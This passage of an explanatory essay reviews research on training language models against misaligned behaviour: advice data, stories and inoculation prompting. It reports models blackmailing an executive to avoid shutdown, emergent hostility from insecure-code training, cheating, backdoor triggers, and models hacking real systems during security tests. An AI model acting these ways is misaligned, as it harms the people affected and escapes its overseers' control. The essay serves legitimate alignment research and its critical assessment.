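| Test-like dilemmas, right action with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

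Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from the behaviour alone. Comparing the two smaller sets of test-like dilemmas supports this, because the situations and actions were much the same in both. The researchers also repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the amount of data didn't cause the difference.

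But more than the reasons changed. For the advice data, a fresh copy of Claude rewrote every response to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so conversations about ethical dilemmas did almost nothing by themselves. The rewriting may have helped by adding reasons, but it could also have improved the advice, tone or consistency of the responses. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers would have to remove them from the rewritten responses without changing the advice.

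### What the audits added

A model that passes after training on test-like dilemmas may have become more principled, or it may have learned to refuse when it recognises a story in which an AI is being tempted. Its responses to the three dilemmas can't show which happened, because it would refuse in either case.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore also used an automated assessment that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on this assessment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score of the models they compared. Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. These two models differ in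 many other ways, so the experiment is better evidence.

Training on a test can leave the developer worse off even when it doesn't harm the model, because the test stops detecting a problem that is still there. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. The later models' scores are more informative than Haiku 4.5's, which means little because that model was also trained on dilemmas similar to the test.

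The training conversations have little in common with the test in form. The person asking for advice faces the dilemma, while the model has nothing to gain and only has to talk. Many people give better advice than they follow, so it is notable that training a model to advise changed how it acted. The conversations are much closer to the test in theme. To create the data, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its interests, and asked which principles in the constitution were relevant. The users in the resulting conversations could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or getting round oversight, and the AI in the test faces the same temptation. The result is good evidence that training can carry over from talking to acting, but weaker evidence that the model would do better on moral questions of a different kind.

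### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training without any examples of the model talking to users. They took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it further on documents that Claude wrote. Some were imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution. Others were stories about AIs that behave well, none written with blackmail in mind. They then briefly gave the model ordinary chat training.

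Training on more than 300 million tokens of this material, including some stories, reduced the rate of blackmail from over 60% to 25%. A version that emphasised the stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the table, because they cover only blackmail, in models with much less chat training. In another experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories whose characters set healthy boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. This reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the other documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have had the same effect.

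This training set was the least like the test, so it gives the best evidence that something general had changed. What changed is less clear. The researchers say the stories alter what the model predicts an AI in such a scene will do. A model might learn that fictional AIs tend to be decent and continue the scene accordingly.

The documents raise a similar doubt, because a model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. The experimental models that knew the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had learned more than the words. But training on more documents could be expected to improve both, so the correlation doesn't show that the knowledge caused the behaviour. After training, the models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, a gap that remained in Claude Opus 4.5. We would expect this from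 a model that had learned a good deal about a character called Claude without fully taking on that character.

The improvements survived further training. Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a smaller model the same reinforcement learning, and those that started out better behaved stayed ahead. But all of this training was meant to make the model less harmful, and they don't claim that the effect would last if the rewards encouraged cheating.

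### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Developers sometimes have training data that teach a useful skill together with a bad trait, and want the model to learn only the skill. In experiments from late 2025, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that asking for the bad trait during training helps with this (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025).

In the simplest experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used Spanish and capitals for unrelated questions too. The researchers then put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, without changing the answers. When they tested the model without the instruction, it replied in English, still often in capitals. When the training instruction was to capitalise instead, and they again removed it for testing, the model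 replied in Spanish with almost no capitals.

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. Training raises the probability of each answer in the data, and it pushes harder the less likely the model thought that answer was. If there are only two possible answers, the push on the model's score for the correct one is

push = 1 − probability the model already gives that answer

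Suppose the model would use Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The push towards Spanish is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. Spanish answers could come from the model's own tendencies or from the instruction, and once the instruction accounts for them, training does little to change the model's tendencies. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so it doesn't weaken the push towards them.

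The same method worked on more worrying traits. Betley and colleagues had found earlier that a model trained to write insecure code also became hostile to people in conversations unrelated to programming. Tan and colleagues reproduced this, and got similar results from training on examples of cheating at tasks and even on harmless but odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples removed most of the hostility. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Betley and colleagues had also noticed that the hostility didn't develop when users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching. This fits the same explanation, since the request gives a reason for the code to be insecure.

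Two checks suggest that the instruction works because of its content. An instruction with nearly the same wording, but no mention of flawed code, had no protective effect. In the other check, the researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers. Although "You are Bob" doesn't mention Spanish, it held back the Spanish about as well as an instruction that named the language. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

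The method has other gaps:

- Protected models still gave hostile answers on rare occasions, and a system prompt about the code they write could bring the hostility back, even though it didn't ask for any.
- Small changes of wording mattered. Instructions that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only evil.
- When the training data taught the model to misbehave only after a secret trigger, the plain "evil" instruction did much less. The researchers had to say that the assistant was evil only when the user's message contained something unusual.
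- Holding back Spanish also made GPT-4.1 less likely to learn capitals, though this did not happen with the Qwen model.

Tan and colleagues suspect that the model still learns the trait but ties it to a cue. This is useful when the trait is bad, but the same process could explain why good behaviour sometimes stays limited to situations like those in training. If every example of good behaviour comes from a polite chat, the chat can account for the behaviour, just as the instruction accounted for the Spanish, and training does less to make the model behave well elsewhere.

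Some details of Anthropic's experiments fit this idea. Kutasov and colleagues deleted the instruction to be ethical before training, so the transcript contained no request for the ethical reasoning that followed. They also mention putting an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses during training, which reduced misbehaviour by more. Good behaviour is surprising after such an instruction, so training should push the model strongly towards it. Neither group set out to test this connection, and it remains a conjecture.

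### How often training stays narrow

In December 2026, seven months after the report on advice and stories, Lindsey (2026) gave a more pessimistic view in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside the models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a statement of research priorities, not an experimental result, but it comes from people who can see many unpublished training runs. It is compatible with the May results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training had only narrow effects, and the advice and stories were the best of many attempts.

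Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Their written reasons are therefore a less complete guide to what they are doing. After training on advice, a model in the blackmail test lists its options, considers exposing the affair and rejects it as a betrayal of ethical principles. Those reasons may have determined its choice. But the training data were full of such reasoning, so the model might also write it because similar responses usually include it.

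Evidence from outside the dilemmas is even less reassuring. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another in August, involving Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that blackmails Kyle so that it can continue its assigned work shows much the same willingness. However, the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and the exercises required them to attack computers. A model could also have misjudged which systems belonged to the exercise, and its false belief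 would then look like a bad value. Even so, a perfect score on blackmail was evidently a poor guide to behaviour in these tests.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten failures, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents worked on one failure at a time. Privacy violations, for example, had three benchmarks of their own, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). A privacy fix that also works on another privacy test has passed a narrower check than advice that prevents blackmail.

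This research came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, so it isn't an independent replication. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies may get different results from their methods, and call for other laboratories to repeat the work. Inoculation prompting has broader support. Tan and colleagues worked mostly outside the large AI companies and tested models from two developers. They also cite Wichers and colleagues, who got good results with small open models, and Azarbal and colleagues, who found that a similar method reduced cheating in reinforcement learning, a setting Tan and colleagues did not test.

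### What a new situation can rule out

Testing a model in an unfamiliar situation can show that its good behaviour does not depend on the features the developers changed. The advice experiment showed that the model did not have to see an AI resisting temptation to resist it, but the model may still have been responding to something the two situations share, such as any mention of breaking rules for a good cause. Invariance methods have the same limitation because they can discard only the features that differ between the settings.

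A test can also lose its independence when developers use it to choose training data, even if no one trains on the test itself. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their data by how well the resulting models did in the dilemmas. With enough versions, some will do well partly by luck, or because they suit those particular dilemmas. The wider assessment guards against this, provided that developers don't also use it to choose the data.

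The blackmail test also counts only bad actions, so a model that never mentions anyone's private affairs would pass. One remedy is to keep the familiar scene but change which action is right. Suppose the emails show that Kyle takes bribes, and the model's assigned job is to report bribery to the company's lawyers. Reporting him would also happen to delay the wipe. An aversion to coercion would give the model no reason to stay silent, but a learned habit of leaving personal secrets alone whenever it faces a shutdown might keep it from reporting him. A second scenario could drop the emails and the shutdown and give the model an incentive to coerce someone in a setting unlike any in its training. If the model reported Kyle in the first scenario and refused to coerce anyone in the second, its behavior would be hard to explain as a response to the scene alone.
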